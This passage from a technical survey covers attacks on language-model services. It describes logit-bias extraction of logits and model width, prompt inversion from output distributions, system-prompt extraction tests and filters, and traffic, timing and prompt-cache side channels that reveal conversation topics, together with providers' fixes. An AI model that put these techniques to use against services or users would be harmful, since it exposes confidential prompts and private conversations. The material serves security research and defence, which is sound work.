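An attacker can use the bias to bring unlikely tokens into view. In the first row of the toy example, the fourth token has a logit of −1 and would not appear among the top two. Adding a bias of 10 raises it to 9. The service now returns log-probabilities of about −0.01 for the fourth token and −5.01 for the fifth, which was previously the likeliest. If y is a returned log-probability, z a logit, B the bias and R the reference token, then

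z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

In this example, the calculation gives −0.01 + 5.01 − 10 = −5, the true difference between the logits −1 and 4. The attack needs only differences, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Each reply contains five log-probabilities, one of them for the reference token, so an attacker learns four logits per query. Recovering one complete logit vector for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 25,000 queries.

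Returning less information slows an attacker down but does not prevent the attack. Carlini and colleagues considered a service that returns only the top token's log-probability and allows only a bias of −1. If the attacker applies that bias to another token with a probability of 10%, the top token's probability rises by about 6.7%, because the penalised token takes a smaller share of the total. The attacker can use the size of the rise to calculate the penalised token's original probability, which the service never returned.

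The attack works even without log-probabilities. The attacker raises the bias on a token until the model outputs it, and the bias needed equals the gap between that token's logit and the highest one. By testing many tokens at once, Carlini and colleagues recovered logits to about 18 bits of precision with 3.7 queries per logit. The attacker sees only one token per reply but recovers nearly all the logits. A threat model that describes the attacker's view as "text only" and omits the bias setting would not cover this attack.

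Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found a way to reduce the number of queries further. Once someone has mapped a model's subspace, d of its scores determine all the others, just as the first two logits determine the other three in the toy model. For a model with a width of 4,096 and five log-probabilities per reply, getting a new full vector then takes about 800 queries instead of 20,000 or more. One person could do the mapping and share the result with everyone else.

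### What the attacks recovered from commercial models

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its production models, with these results:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12, estimated |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000, estimated |
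| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000, estimated |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right. The researchers extracted the output layers of only ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterwards. The attacks were cheap, but finding the width of a gpt-3.5-turbo model took up to 40 million queries, so a limit on queries would have been more of an obstacle than the cost.

Finlayson and colleagues estimated the width of a later gpt-3.5-turbo version from nearly 6,000 next-token distributions, for less than $1,000. Their figure of 4,096 is partly a guess. Their measurements indicated a width between 4,600 and 4,650, and they chose the nearest lower power of two because designers often use powers of two and corrupted replies would inflate the estimate. They also suggested that the model had around 7 billion active parameters, like other models of that width. This inference is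 weaker because width alone doesn't determine the number of layers.

Both results were the first of their kind for deployed language models, but they are of modest practical value to a thief. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate harm from losing the output layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to the layers below, where the computation is no longer linear. They were also unsure whether such attacks add much to the existing threat of training a copy on a model's replies.

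After the researchers reported the problem, OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive, but the published accounts give few details. Finlayson and colleagues thought that OpenAI was relying on the attack being inefficient without log-probabilities, and pointed out that their own shortcut removes much of that inefficiency. OpenAI may already have made the attack harder in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining log-probabilities with "echo", an option that returned scores for the prompt's own tokens.

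Removing logit bias would have stopped every attack known to either group, but customers who need it would have lost it. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would serve some of them. Forbidding customers to use logit bias and log-probabilities together is milder, but it only makes the attack about ten times more expensive. Carlini and colleagues also tried to disguise the width of GPT-2 Small by adding dimensions of random noise, so that an attacker would measure 1,024 instead of 768. This hides the width but does not protect the prompt from the attacks described next.

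### From scores back to the prompt

The next-token distribution depends on all the preceding text, including text the user can't see. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested how long earlier text continues to affect the distribution. They replaced one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia passages and compared the model's distributions at later points in the two versions. The probabilities of likely tokens soon became almost the same, but small differences persisted among unlikely tokens, which hardly ever appear in a reply.

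The researchers then trained a separate model on about two million prompts to reconstruct a prompt from its next-token distribution. Given one distribution per prompt from Llama 2 Chat, the model recovered 23.4% of unseen prompts word for word. A similar model that was given only the reply text recovered none word for word.

That comparison made text look far safer than it is. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) repeated it with a better attack on text. They also introduced an attack that reads the distributions at many successive steps of the reply, reasoning that a detail from the prompt may not affect the distribution until the model reaches the relevant part of its answer. They used the subspace result to reduce the number of log-probabilities this attack needs. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimate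 that about 4,600 log-probabilities per step would carry the same information as all 100,277.

For each view, the table gives the share of prompts that the best attack recovered word for word from Llama 2 Chat. The code and chat prompts come from collections that the attackers had not trained on.

| What the observer sees | General instructions | Code prompts | Chat prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
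| One full distribution | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| Full distributions at up to 64 steps | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

On general instructions, the difference between the text and one distribution is within sampling error, but on code prompts the text is about twice as useful. One distribution covers only the first step of a reply, so its observer doesn't see what the model wrote after that. The result is therefore consistent with the rule that a richer view is never worse. Because the model always picked the likeliest token here, an observer who has full distributions at every step can also work out the text, and does best in all three columns.

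It is uncertain how much of this applies to current services. A version of the attack that recovered 45.4% of general instructions from Llama 2 Chat, released in 2023, recovered 32.6% from the newer Llama 3 Instruct. Nazir and colleagues suspect that more thorough training after the initial stage makes prompts harder to recover, but they did not isolate the cause. Morris and colleagues also capped sequences at 64 tokens in their experiments, while a commercial agent's system prompt can be many times longer. Recovering a long prompt word for word should be much rarer, though an attacker may need only one sentence of it.

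An attacker who can send requests to the model may not need scores. On the original Llama 2, which had no chat training, the best of a set of handwritten requests recovered 64.5% of the chat prompts exactly, compared with 35.4% for the attack on many distributions. The researchers attribute this to the original model's tendency to repeat its input. The same requests recovered nothing on Llama 2 Chat, so the ranking of two attacks can reverse when the provider changes how it trains the model.

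Text also limits inversion, however good the attack, because many prompts may produce the same reply. If the reply is "Bogotá", the question may have asked for Colombia's capital or for its largest city. *PTP* (2026) trains a model to generate the prompt backwards from the reversed reply, and defines success as finding a prompt that could have produced the observed reply. An evaluator who wants to know whether the user's own words leaked therefore has to compare the result with the true prompt.

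An attacker who sees more replies can narrow down the hidden prompt further, so *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* gives its two attackers different access. The first, at the last stage of a shared computation, sees a single reply to another person's prompt. The second is a customer who wants the system prompt and can collect as many replies to it as the service allows. An evaluation of the first attacker is therefore little evidence of what the second could recover.

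### System prompts and text-only observers

In most studies of system-prompt leakage, the attacker is a customer who collects replies. The broadest recent test of this attacker is a capture-the-flag test by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, in which 296 of 363 models revealed a secret code. The test counted a leak only if a reply contained an exact copy of the code's 16 characters, so a model that wrote the code in another notation or revealed only half of it would have passed.

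Some models took much more effort to attack than others. Most of the successful conversations needed only a single message. The campaign began with a set of ready-made techniques, which extracted the code from 234 models. An AI agent working alone for about five and a half hours then added 59 more, and techniques from the research literature added two. Finally, a human steering the agent added one, after roughly 2,700 conversations with 68 of the most resistant models.

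The overall figure of 82% covers a catalogue that includes old models, cheap models and niche role-play models. Newer models from the large developers did much better. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7 were among the 50 models that never revealed the code, while Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.5 did reveal it. A company that uses one of the newest models would be wrong to put its risk at 82%.

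The study also does not show that the chance of success is zero. The steered phase averaged about 40 conversations per model. If the conversations were independent, an attack with a 7% chance of success in each would still fail in all 40 about one time in twenty. The study also did not test whether models are less likely to reveal a credit-card number than a random code, or more likely to reveal ordinary instructions.

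An attacker can also learn from refusals. The researchers noticed that although Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro never printed the secret code, its behaviour could let an attacker check guesses at it. They treated this as a single observation and did not count it as a capture. This resembles the label-only attack on membership, in that an observer who sees only "refused" or "answered" can still learn from which inputs change the outcome.

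Filtering is the usual response to such attacks. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* describes a filter that examines each query and links similar queries within a session, to catch attackers who spread an extraction over several innocent-looking questions. Against two automated attacks that adjusted to the replies, the filter held exact leakage of the prompt to 0–1% and leakage of recognisable fragments to 1–9%. It wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of legitimate queries.

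Its threat model assumes that an attacker sends all queries in one session and does not work with others across accounts. These assumptions suit a filter that looks for patterns over time, but they are harder to rely on in practice because opening a second account is often cheap. The low leakage figures apply to an attacker with only one account.

Log-probabilities can also help the defender. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Model's Tell*, append a short sentence announcing a disclosure to each incoming query and measure the probability the model assigns to that sentence before it writes a reply. Queries designed to extract the prompt shift this probability in recognisable ways. A small classifier trained on these measurements had an AUROC between 0.944 and 0.996 on attacks it had not seen, across eleven open models. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen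 attack a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless query, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The method depends on who can see the model's probabilities. Zhang and colleagues assume that the provider can see them and the attacker sees only text. A customer who could read the probabilities for sentences they chose might use them to test guesses about the system prompt. The "echo" option that OpenAI restricted in 2023 returned such probabilities.

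### What providers show, and why

People who run open-weight models themselves can see the most today. Zhang and colleagues note that vLLM and SGLang, two common programs for serving such models, provide log-probabilities for the input as a standard feature. A company that builds a service on either program decides whether to give them to its customers, so an evaluator can't infer what customers see from the name of the model.

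Commercial interfaces have varied in what they return. In mid-2025, Nazir and colleagues reported that OpenAI's interface offered logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token, which together are enough to reconstruct other tokens' scores through repeated queries. Anthropic's interface returned no log-probabilities at that time. Providers also differed in how much of a model's reasoning they returned. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its o1 model in 2024 and showed a summary, and Anthropic moved to summaries for its Claude 4 models in 2025, while DeepSeek returned the full reasoning of its R1 model. Providers change these settings between releases and sometimes between models, so a security claim made in late 2026 needs a record of the fields the service returned on the day of the test.

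OpenAI gave three reasons for hiding o1's reasoning: user experience, competitive advantage, and its wish to monitor the reasoning for signs of trouble. Hiding the reasoning helps with monitoring because a model trained to make its reasoning fit for customers to read might learn to leave out what a monitor needs to see.

The competitive risk is largely that another developer will copy the service by training its own model on the replies, a practice known as distillation. More detailed replies make better training material. Text shows which token was chosen at each step. A full probability distribution also shows how likely every other token was, and a reasoning trace shows intermediate steps that the final answer omits. How good such copies become is disputed. Morris and colleagues cite research from 2023 suggesting that imitation may reproduce a model's style but not its knowledge, though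 that research predates reasoning models. Hiding the token probabilities still leaves the text available for copying.

Reasoning can also expose the system prompt. In experiments by Kaneko and Baldwin, attackers needed far fewer queries when they could read the model's reasoning. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues obtained no codes from the most resistant models in 556 conversations that asked for visible working. However, they were asking for reasoning inside an ordinary reply, which differs from reading a separate reasoning field. A summary of the reasoning should reveal less than the full trace, but it can still expose a confidential instruction by repeating it.

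Services have good reasons to show more. A developer whose application misfiles a complaint can see from the log-probabilities whether the model gave the right category nearly as much probability as the one it chose, or almost none. Researchers use the same numbers to study how confident a model is and which answers it gives higher probability.

Finlayson and colleagues make the strongest case for outside scrutiny. The subspace of a model's scores can be used to identify the model. When they compared saved versions of one small open model, an output from one version fitted that version's subspace but not those of the versions just before and after it. A customer could use this to detect a silent update. If the scores change but the subspace stays the same, the provider has probably changed the hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the subspace changes completely, the provider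 has probably retrained or replaced the model. The same test could expose a company that sells an open model in breach of its licence, although the company could evade it by retraining the model slightly.

They concluded in 2024 that these benefits outweighed the harm to providers, partly because prompt inversion was a known threat that their method only made cheaper. That argument looks weaker now, because cost often keeps a known attack from being used, and all three of them later worked on the 2025 study that more than doubled the share of prompts recovered from Llama 2 Chat. The case for scrutiny still holds, but it doesn't require giving every customer full scores. A provider could give auditors the scores for prompts that contain nothing confidential and return only text to the public. Its claim of secrecy would then have to cover both auditors and the public, and a test against the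 public interface would be evidence only about what the public can learn.

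## Observers of traffic, timing and shared caches

The network carrier and the co-tenant, another customer of the same service, can each learn about a conversation without reading any of its text. An evaluator who tests only the returned text and scores will miss what the carrier can infer and what the co-tenant could learn by timing responses.

### What encryption leaves visible

Web services encrypt their traffic with the TLS protocol. The ciphers it commonly uses turn a message of n bytes into one of n + C bytes, where C is a small constant, so the carrier can work out the length of the original. If a service sends each reply whole, the carrier learns only the reply's approximate length, which matters little. But most chat services stream their replies, and a service that sends each token in its own message reveals the length of every token.

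In March 2024 Cloudflare, a network company that also hosts language models, published an example of how packet lengths reveal token lengths. Its engineers asked a Llama 2 model to tell them something about Portugal and recorded the packets. The first had a length of 95 and carried the four-character token "Port". The next had a length of 93 and carried the two-character token "ug". Subtracting the character count leaves 91 both times, which is the length of the fixed wrapping around each token. An observer who knows that figure can work out the length of other tokens, so a packet of length 98 should hold a token of seven characters. When a service resends the whole reply so far with each new token, as some do, the observer instead subtracts the length of each message from that of the next.

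### From token lengths to sentences

Many different texts can match the same list of lengths. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that says a woman has one thing and another, where the observer knows only that the nouns have four and five letters. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, so those two nouns alone allow nearly 800,000 grammatical sentences.

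The researchers narrowed the choice by treating the problem as translation. Their program split the sequence of token lengths into segments at tokens of length one, which are almost always punctuation. Tokens for words usually include the space before them, so even "a" has a length of two. A language model trained on ChatGPT's replies then translated the lengths in the opening segment into English. A second model did the same for each later segment, using the text guessed for the previous one as context. Both models produced several candidates, and the program kept the one with the highest confidence.

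Weiss and colleagues tested this on 10,000 GPT-4 replies. They scored each guess from −1 to 1 for how similar its meaning was to that of the true text, and counted the topic as inferred if the score exceeded 0.5.

| Result | Opening segment | Whole reply |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity above 0.5 (topic inferred) | 54.5% | 38.0% |
| Similarity above 0.9 | 28.9% | 5.5% |
| Every character right | 13.8% | 0.3% |

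The paper's best-known figures cover only the opening segment of each response, roughly the first sentence. It reports that the attack reconstructs 29% of these segments and infers the topic of 55%. Openings are easier to reconstruct because assistants tend to start in stock ways, often by repeating the question. That repetition also makes openings valuable to an attacker, since it may reveal what the user asked.

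The threshold for "topic inferred" is generous. One guess that passed said that certain foods help with weight loss and inflammation, when the true reply was about mental focus and productivity. Another said that alcohol harms sleep patterns, when the true reply was about liver function. These guesses would tell an attacker that someone had asked about food or alcohol, but would mislead one who wanted to know the medical complaint.

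These results also come from clean sequences with no missing tokens. On traffic captured from the web versions of ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, the attack inferred the topic of 30–53% of opening segments. Through OpenAI's programming interface, which sent tokens in pairs, the rate was 17.7%. Prior knowledge mattered even more, since the success rate on clean opening segments fell from 54.5% to about 5% when the researchers trained their model on general web text instead of ChatGPT's replies.

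Cloudflare's engineers reproduced the researchers' examples, but found that accuracy varied considerably with other language models and prompts. They also pointed out that the attacker has no way to check a guess. The attack's confidence scores help it choose between candidates, but a fluent sentence may match the original exactly or share only its conjunctions. A carrier that reconstructs a reply may therefore never learn whether it is correct, unlike someone guessing a password, who finds out at once.

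### Recognising a topic without reading the text

A government that wants to find people who discuss a forbidden subject doesn't need their exact words, only the topic. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a study by two Microsoft researchers, tested whether packet sizes and timings are enough to recognise a topic. The researchers chose the legality of money laundering and wrote 100 variants of the question with the help of a language model. They sent each variant 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, mixed in with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They added random spaces to make every request unique, so that caching by the provider would not distort the timings.

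The researchers then trained classifiers to separate the two groups using the recorded traffic. They held back 20 of the 100 variants for testing, so a classifier could not succeed just by remembering a particular wording. They measured success by AUPRC, which averages precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and recall is the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier flags. Random guessing would score about 50% on this data, and a perfect classifier would score 100%.

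In the results table, 13 of the 28 models reached 98% or more, although the paper's text gives the number as 17. The lowest, Amazon's Nova Lite, scored 71.2%. For some models, nearly all the information was in the sizes. Sizes alone gave 100.0% for Mistral Large, and timings alone gave 64.3% at best.

The experiment was easier than real surveillance in some ways. All the variants mean roughly the same thing and should draw similar replies, so a broader subject such as "tax trouble" would probably be harder to recognise. The unrelated questions were also short and came from one website, while real customers paste in documents, write code and hold long conversations. McDonald and Bar Or also give reasons to expect that a real attacker could do better. In a larger test on one model, accuracy kept rising as they added training data, and they did not try combining several messages from the same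 conversation.

### What happens when the topic is rare

Almost half the conversations in that experiment were about money laundering. On a real network the share would be tiny, and this changes what a flag means. Suppose a carrier's detector flags half of the conversations on a topic and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. If p is the share of conversations on the topic, then

precision = 0.5p / (0.5p + 0.001(1 − p))

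For a million conversations, the formula gives the following:

| Share on the topic | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 250,000 | 500 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 5,000 | 990 | 83% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 4.8% |

Every row uses the same detector. When the topic is rare, wrong flags on unrelated conversations far outnumber the correct flags. For half of its flags to be correct in the last row, the detector could wrongly flag only one unrelated conversation in 20,000.

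McDonald and Bar Or estimate precision for a topic that makes up about one conversation in 10,000. For 17 models, they report 100% precision while catching 20% of the target conversations. They describe these figures as extrapolations and advise caution, with good reason. Several models in their table drop from 100% to 10.5% precision as recall rises from 20% to 50%, and a single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated test questions would produce exactly that drop. So "100%" seems to mean no false alarms among a couple of thousand questions. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.13%, which would give a detector that catches 20% of the targets a precision of about 1.5%. The true precision could therefore be anywhere between 1.5% and 100%, and only a test with far more unrelated conversations could narrow that range.

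A detector with low precision can still be useful. In the last row of the table, a flagged conversation is nearly 500 times as likely as an average one to be on the topic. A security service could use that to decide whom to watch more closely, although a court could not rely on it.

Repeated observations also help the carrier. Each flag multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.001, or 500. One flag raises them from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 20, and a flag on another conversation by the same person raises them to about 25 to 1. This assumes that both conversations are on the topic or neither is, and that the detector's mistakes are independent. The second assumption may well fail, because a bank's compliance officer who asks short legal questions every day could set off the same false alarm every day.

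### Padding, batching and fake packets

A provider can make packets less informative by changing their size, number or timing. Cloudflare chose random padding, the simplest remedy Weiss and colleagues suggested. It added a field called "p", containing a string of random length, to every streamed message. The customer's software ignores the field, and the carrier can no longer subtract a fixed 91 to find the token's length. Cloudflare applied this to the models it hosts and to traffic its gateway passes on from other providers.

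Batching sends several tokens together, so the carrier sees fewer and coarser signals. Packet injection mixes fake messages with the real ones. McDonald and Bar Or tested each defence on GPT-4o mini, which they picked for their summary because it was both highly vulnerable and hard to protect.

| Defence | AUPRC without it | AUPRC with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger messages |
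| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Less smooth streaming |
| Packet injection | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

The researchers tested padding on Microsoft's live service, but simulated batching and injection on recorded traffic. Batches of five or more tokens removed most of the risk for most of the models they simulated. But in the main experiment, the attack scored 99.0% against Alibaba's Qwen2.5 Turbo, which already sent about 4.4 tokens per message. Injection lowered the size-based attack's score from 90.0% to 72.1% for Grok 3 mini, but did not help for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

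The defences lower the score by only four or five points, and the researchers stress that none of them is complete, but they judge that random padding probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques. The base-rate calculation shows how both can be true. When a topic is rare, a few extra false alarms per thousand conversations ruin the detector's precision, though they hardly change a score computed on evenly mixed data. The defence is much weaker for someone the carrier already suspects, because the topic is then no longer rare.

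McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI addressed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft used random padding like Cloudflare's. Some other providers declined to act, and several had not replied by November. The attack results for the 28 models all predate these fixes, so they are a poor guide to what a carrier can now learn from the same companies' traffic.

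Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten open-weight models. A classifier used the sizes, directions and timings of the transmissions to pick the right category of prompt out of six, such as code generation or summarisation, 76.7% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. It was 97.7% accurate at identifying which of the ten models was answering.

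This confirms that streamed replies leak information even from models and prompts that earlier studies did not use. But the researchers ran the models on their own server, without any commercial provider's padding, and captured the traffic at the user's end, before other networks could disturb the timings. The observer also knew all the possible categories in advance and had labelled recordings of each. Each category had only ten different prompts, each repeated 100 times per model, so a classifier may partly be recognising individual prompts rather than categories.

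Pouryousef and colleagues extended the test to teams of AI agents working on ten kinds of task, and identified the kind of task with up to 90.7% accuracy. A single agent's traffic was enough to identify it, so an observer who sees one connection may learn what the whole team is doing. The researchers also mention NetEcho, a recent attack that tries to reconstruct prompts and replies by matching recorded traffic against text collected beforehand.

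### Why guessing ahead makes speed depend on content

Padding hides the size of a token but not how long the model took to produce it. That time used to be nearly constant, since a large language model does about the same work for every token. Speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up replies, changed this. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the predictions in a single pass. The large model keeps the predictions that come before the first one it rejects, and replaces the rejected one with its own token.

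Suppose each guess takes 5 milliseconds and each check takes 50. Five guesses and a check then take 75 milliseconds. If the large model accepts all five, the service has produced five tokens in that time. If it rejects the first, the service has produced only one. Predictable text, such as a list of consecutive numbers, therefore arrives faster than text that the small model can't guess. (*Speedbumps* (2026) deals with a different abuse of the same mechanism, in which an attacker deliberately causes rejections to slow a service down.)

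*Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) found signs of such techniques in OpenAI's models. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered easy and hard requests at the same speed. A preview of GPT-4 Turbo from the following winter was 10% faster on easy requests, and the version released in April 2024 was twice as fast on them. Carlini and Nasr then recorded encrypted traffic while a simulated user asked GPT-3.5 for either the first 50 numbers or 50 random numbers. They could identify the request from the timing alone 94.7% of the time.

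The same attack on Claude 3 Opus initially succeeded only 60% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance, because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens in one packet, which distorted the timings. But each token had its own wrapper of about 150 bytes, so an observer could work out how many tokens a packet held from its size. Once the researchers corrected for this, accuracy rose to 100%. An evaluator who tested only timing would have concluded that Claude was fairly safe from this observer.

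Carlini and Nasr acknowledge that telling two known messages apart is an artificial task, so they tried to distinguish medical questions from programming questions on ChatGPT's website. They were right about 80% of the time after one message. They could also identify the language of a reply, from ten possibilities, 49% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On open-source systems, where they could follow longer conversations, accuracy on the two topics reached 89.5% to 99.8%, depending on the technique the server used.

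The attacker also has to adapt to changes in the service. Carlini and Nasr trained their attacks on one day and repeated them for a month. The attack on Claude worked just as well at the end of the month. The attack on GPT-4 slowly became less accurate, and the one on GPT-3.5 suddenly became no better than guessing, presumably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model. An attacker could record new training data, so such changes make an attack more work but do not prevent it.

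Timing reveals more if the attacker can also add text to the prompt. Carlini and Nasr imagine an application whose developer controls the template around a user's private text but sees neither the text nor the reply. The developer inserts a question, such as whether the user's secret number begins with a 7. The question is worded awkwardly enough that the small model always predicts "no", while the large model usually answers correctly. If the true answer is "yes", the large model rejects that prediction and the next token arrives late.

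A plain version of the question revealed the answer through timing in 56.2% of trials on an open system. After ten rounds of automatic rewording, the rate rose to 97.2%. The secrets were numbers from 1 to 1,000, and the attack needs many requests from the same user with the same secret, so it is far from a general way to read prompts.

The researchers then gave the attacker the models' weights and used a gradient-based method to search for better questions. The method found none that worked reliably across many secrets, even though the search without the weights had already found some. The white-box test clearly failed because the attack was weak.

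### Counting tokens instead of timing them

*When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) uses packet size to estimate how many tokens the server produced at each step, because network congestion disturbs timings but not sizes. A large packet suggests that the model accepted several guesses, and a small one that it rejected the first. The sequence of packet sizes forms a fingerprint of the reply.

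The scenario was a medical chatbot and an attacker who had recorded its replies to 50 known questions. The attacker's classifier had to identify which of the 50 a patient had asked. The table gives its accuracy for four ways of guessing ahead, at two temperature settings. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Picking a question at random would be right 2% of the time.

| Technique | Source of the guesses | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1.0 |
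|---|---|---|---|
| REST | A store of existing text | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | The model's own earlier output | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | The model's internal features | 77.6% | 24% |

A real patient would rarely use one of the 50 sentences that the attacker had prepared for. When the attacker had only similar material, such as questions about the most common diseases, accuracy fell to 20–40%. This is well above the 2–6% expected from guessing, but most identifications were still wrong. The high figures apply best to services with a fixed menu of questions.

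REST can also leak its store of text, which may be confidential. A customer who can see how many tokens arrive at each step can test which continuations are in the store. Wei and colleagues extracted the store's contents this way at more than 25 tokens per second.

These results also show the limits of the earlier fixes. The attack kept more than 50% accuracy when every token was padded to the same length, because a packet with three tokens is still three times as long as a packet with one. Combining the tokens from several steps before sending them reduced accuracy by up to 50%. Random padding of whole packets reduced it by 70%, but made packets up to 8.7 times as large. Padding every packet to one fixed size reduced it by 98%, but needed 230 times as much data.

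That last figure applies to a very small amount of data. If a token takes four or five bytes, 230 times as much is about a kilobyte, and a reply of 500 tokens would take about half a megabyte. Most connections could handle this, but the provider would have to pay for it on every reply.

A fixed packet size leaves the timing visible. Carlini and Nasr propose sending one token at regular intervals, or an empty message when no token is ready. At one message every 10 milliseconds, users would notice essentially no delay, but traffic would grow by 50–300%. At one every 80 milliseconds, the extra traffic falls below 10%, and each token arrives 4 to 13 milliseconds later on average. If a provider kept both the rate and the packet size constant, the carrier could observe little except the total length of the reply.

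### What a shared cache reveals to another customer

A co-tenant sees none of this traffic, but can choose which prompts to send. In prompt caching, a server reuses its key-value cache for prompts that begin with the same text, so the first token of the reply arrives sooner. The match has to start at the first token, because the stored vectors for each token depend on all the text before it. For example, "The quick brown fox runs" can reuse part of the cache for "The quick brown fox jumps", but "A quick brown fox jumps" can't.

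Suppose a lawyer pastes a draft merger agreement into an AI assistant, and a trader has obtained its first few pages. The trader sends those pages to the same service and times the reply. If the first token comes unusually quickly and the service shares its cache between customers, someone else has probably sent the same document recently. The trader can then infer that the deal is active without having read any more of the agreement.

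Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, developed a way to detect such sharing from outside. They created prompts of 5,000 random letters, which no other customer could have sent by chance. One account, acting as the victim, sent a prompt up to 25 times to get it into the cache. Another account then sent a prompt whose first 95% was identical and recorded the time to the first token. They also timed entirely new random prompts for comparison.

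If the service has no shared cache, both kinds of prompt should take equally long, apart from random variation. Gu and colleagues collected 250 timings of each kind and applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of replies in each group that arrived within a given time and finds the time at which the shares differ most. They counted caching as detected only if random variation would produce such a large difference less than once in 100 million tests, and they used a stricter threshold when running several tests on the same service. A full test cost between $1.69 and $8.44 on the chat services.

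"Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs" used response times to test 17 providers for caching in September and October 2024, and detected it at eight. At seven of these, including OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, at least one model shared its cache between unrelated customers. The tests also found that Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini shared caches only within an organisation. This matched both companies' documentation, which is good evidence that the method works.

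DeepSeek cached prompts and reported the number of cached tokens in its replies, yet the audit found no significant difference in its timings. The audit therefore can't rule out caching by the other providers where it detected none.

### What an attacker could do with the timing

Detecting a cache from 250 timings is much easier than deciding whether one particular prompt is in it. For single timings, the average precision was mostly around 0.8 in a test where half the prompts were supposed to be in the cache. An attacker who flagged only the fastest replies could be almost certain of each hit but would miss many others. Accuracy was fairly stable for prompts of about 1,000 tokens or more, but no better than guessing for very short ones. The attack is therefore realistic for the trader with several pages of a contract, but not for someone who wants to know whether a neighbour asked a one-line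 medical question. Most documents that an attacker might try will not be in the cache, so a larger share of the apparent hits would be false than in the test.

More than half of the services returned their own processing time, often in undocumented fields of the reply. This made the measurement easier because processing time excludes network delays. For one provider, Replicate, it separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly. An evaluator should include these fields in a list of what customers can observe, even though a developer might never look at them.

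This attacker can't reliably reduce noise by repeating a measurement. Sending a guess to the service puts it in the cache, so a second fast reply may reflect only the attacker's own first request. For OpenAI's and Azure's embedding models, which turn text into vectors for search, the researchers detected cache sharing only after the victim account had sent the same prompt 25 times, possibly because these services spread requests over many servers with separate caches.

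In principle, an attacker could recover an unknown prompt by trying every possible next token and keeping whichever gave the fastest reply. Gu and colleagues tried this and failed, because they could not reliably detect one more cached token and a single mistake ruins every later step. An earlier simulated attack had succeeded, but it averaged more than 200 measurements per token, had no network delay and could clear the cache at will. Gu and colleagues think extraction may be easier when the attacker already knows most of the prompt, such as a standard form with one private field.

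The cache also revealed part of the unpublished design of OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-3-small. The audit found that the model could reuse a cached beginning even when the rest of the text differed, which is possible only if each token's vectors do not depend on later text. Assuming that the model is a transformer, the standard design for language models, this implies a decoder-only architecture, like that of chat models.

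### What providers changed

Gu and colleagues informed the affected providers in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed the cache sharing in its embedding model before the paper appeared. The audit is two years old, so current caching policies may differ.

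Giving each user a separate cache is the most complete remedy that keeps some of the speed. Gu and colleagues expect this to sacrifice little of the benefit of caching, because different users rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. A provider could also delay cached replies so that they take as long as uncached ones. Customers would lose the faster response, but the provider would still save computing power.

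Many providers may prefer a separate cache for each organisation, which protects a company from outsiders but not from its own staff. An employee who guesses the opening of a confidential memo could test whether a colleague has sent it to the model. The provider could still truthfully promise that other customers can't learn about the company's prompts. A company that wants protection between departments can register them as separate organisations, but only if the provider discloses how widely it shares the cache.

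## Observers of agent messages, logs and web trackers

People who can read an AI agent's messages or logs may see a document that someone else sent, whereas a co-tenant has to infer from a fast reply that someone sent it. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, often by calling tools such as a calendar or a search engine. It may write dozens of intermediate texts before it replies, and several agents may share the work. Each of these texts is an observation channel for anyone who can read it.

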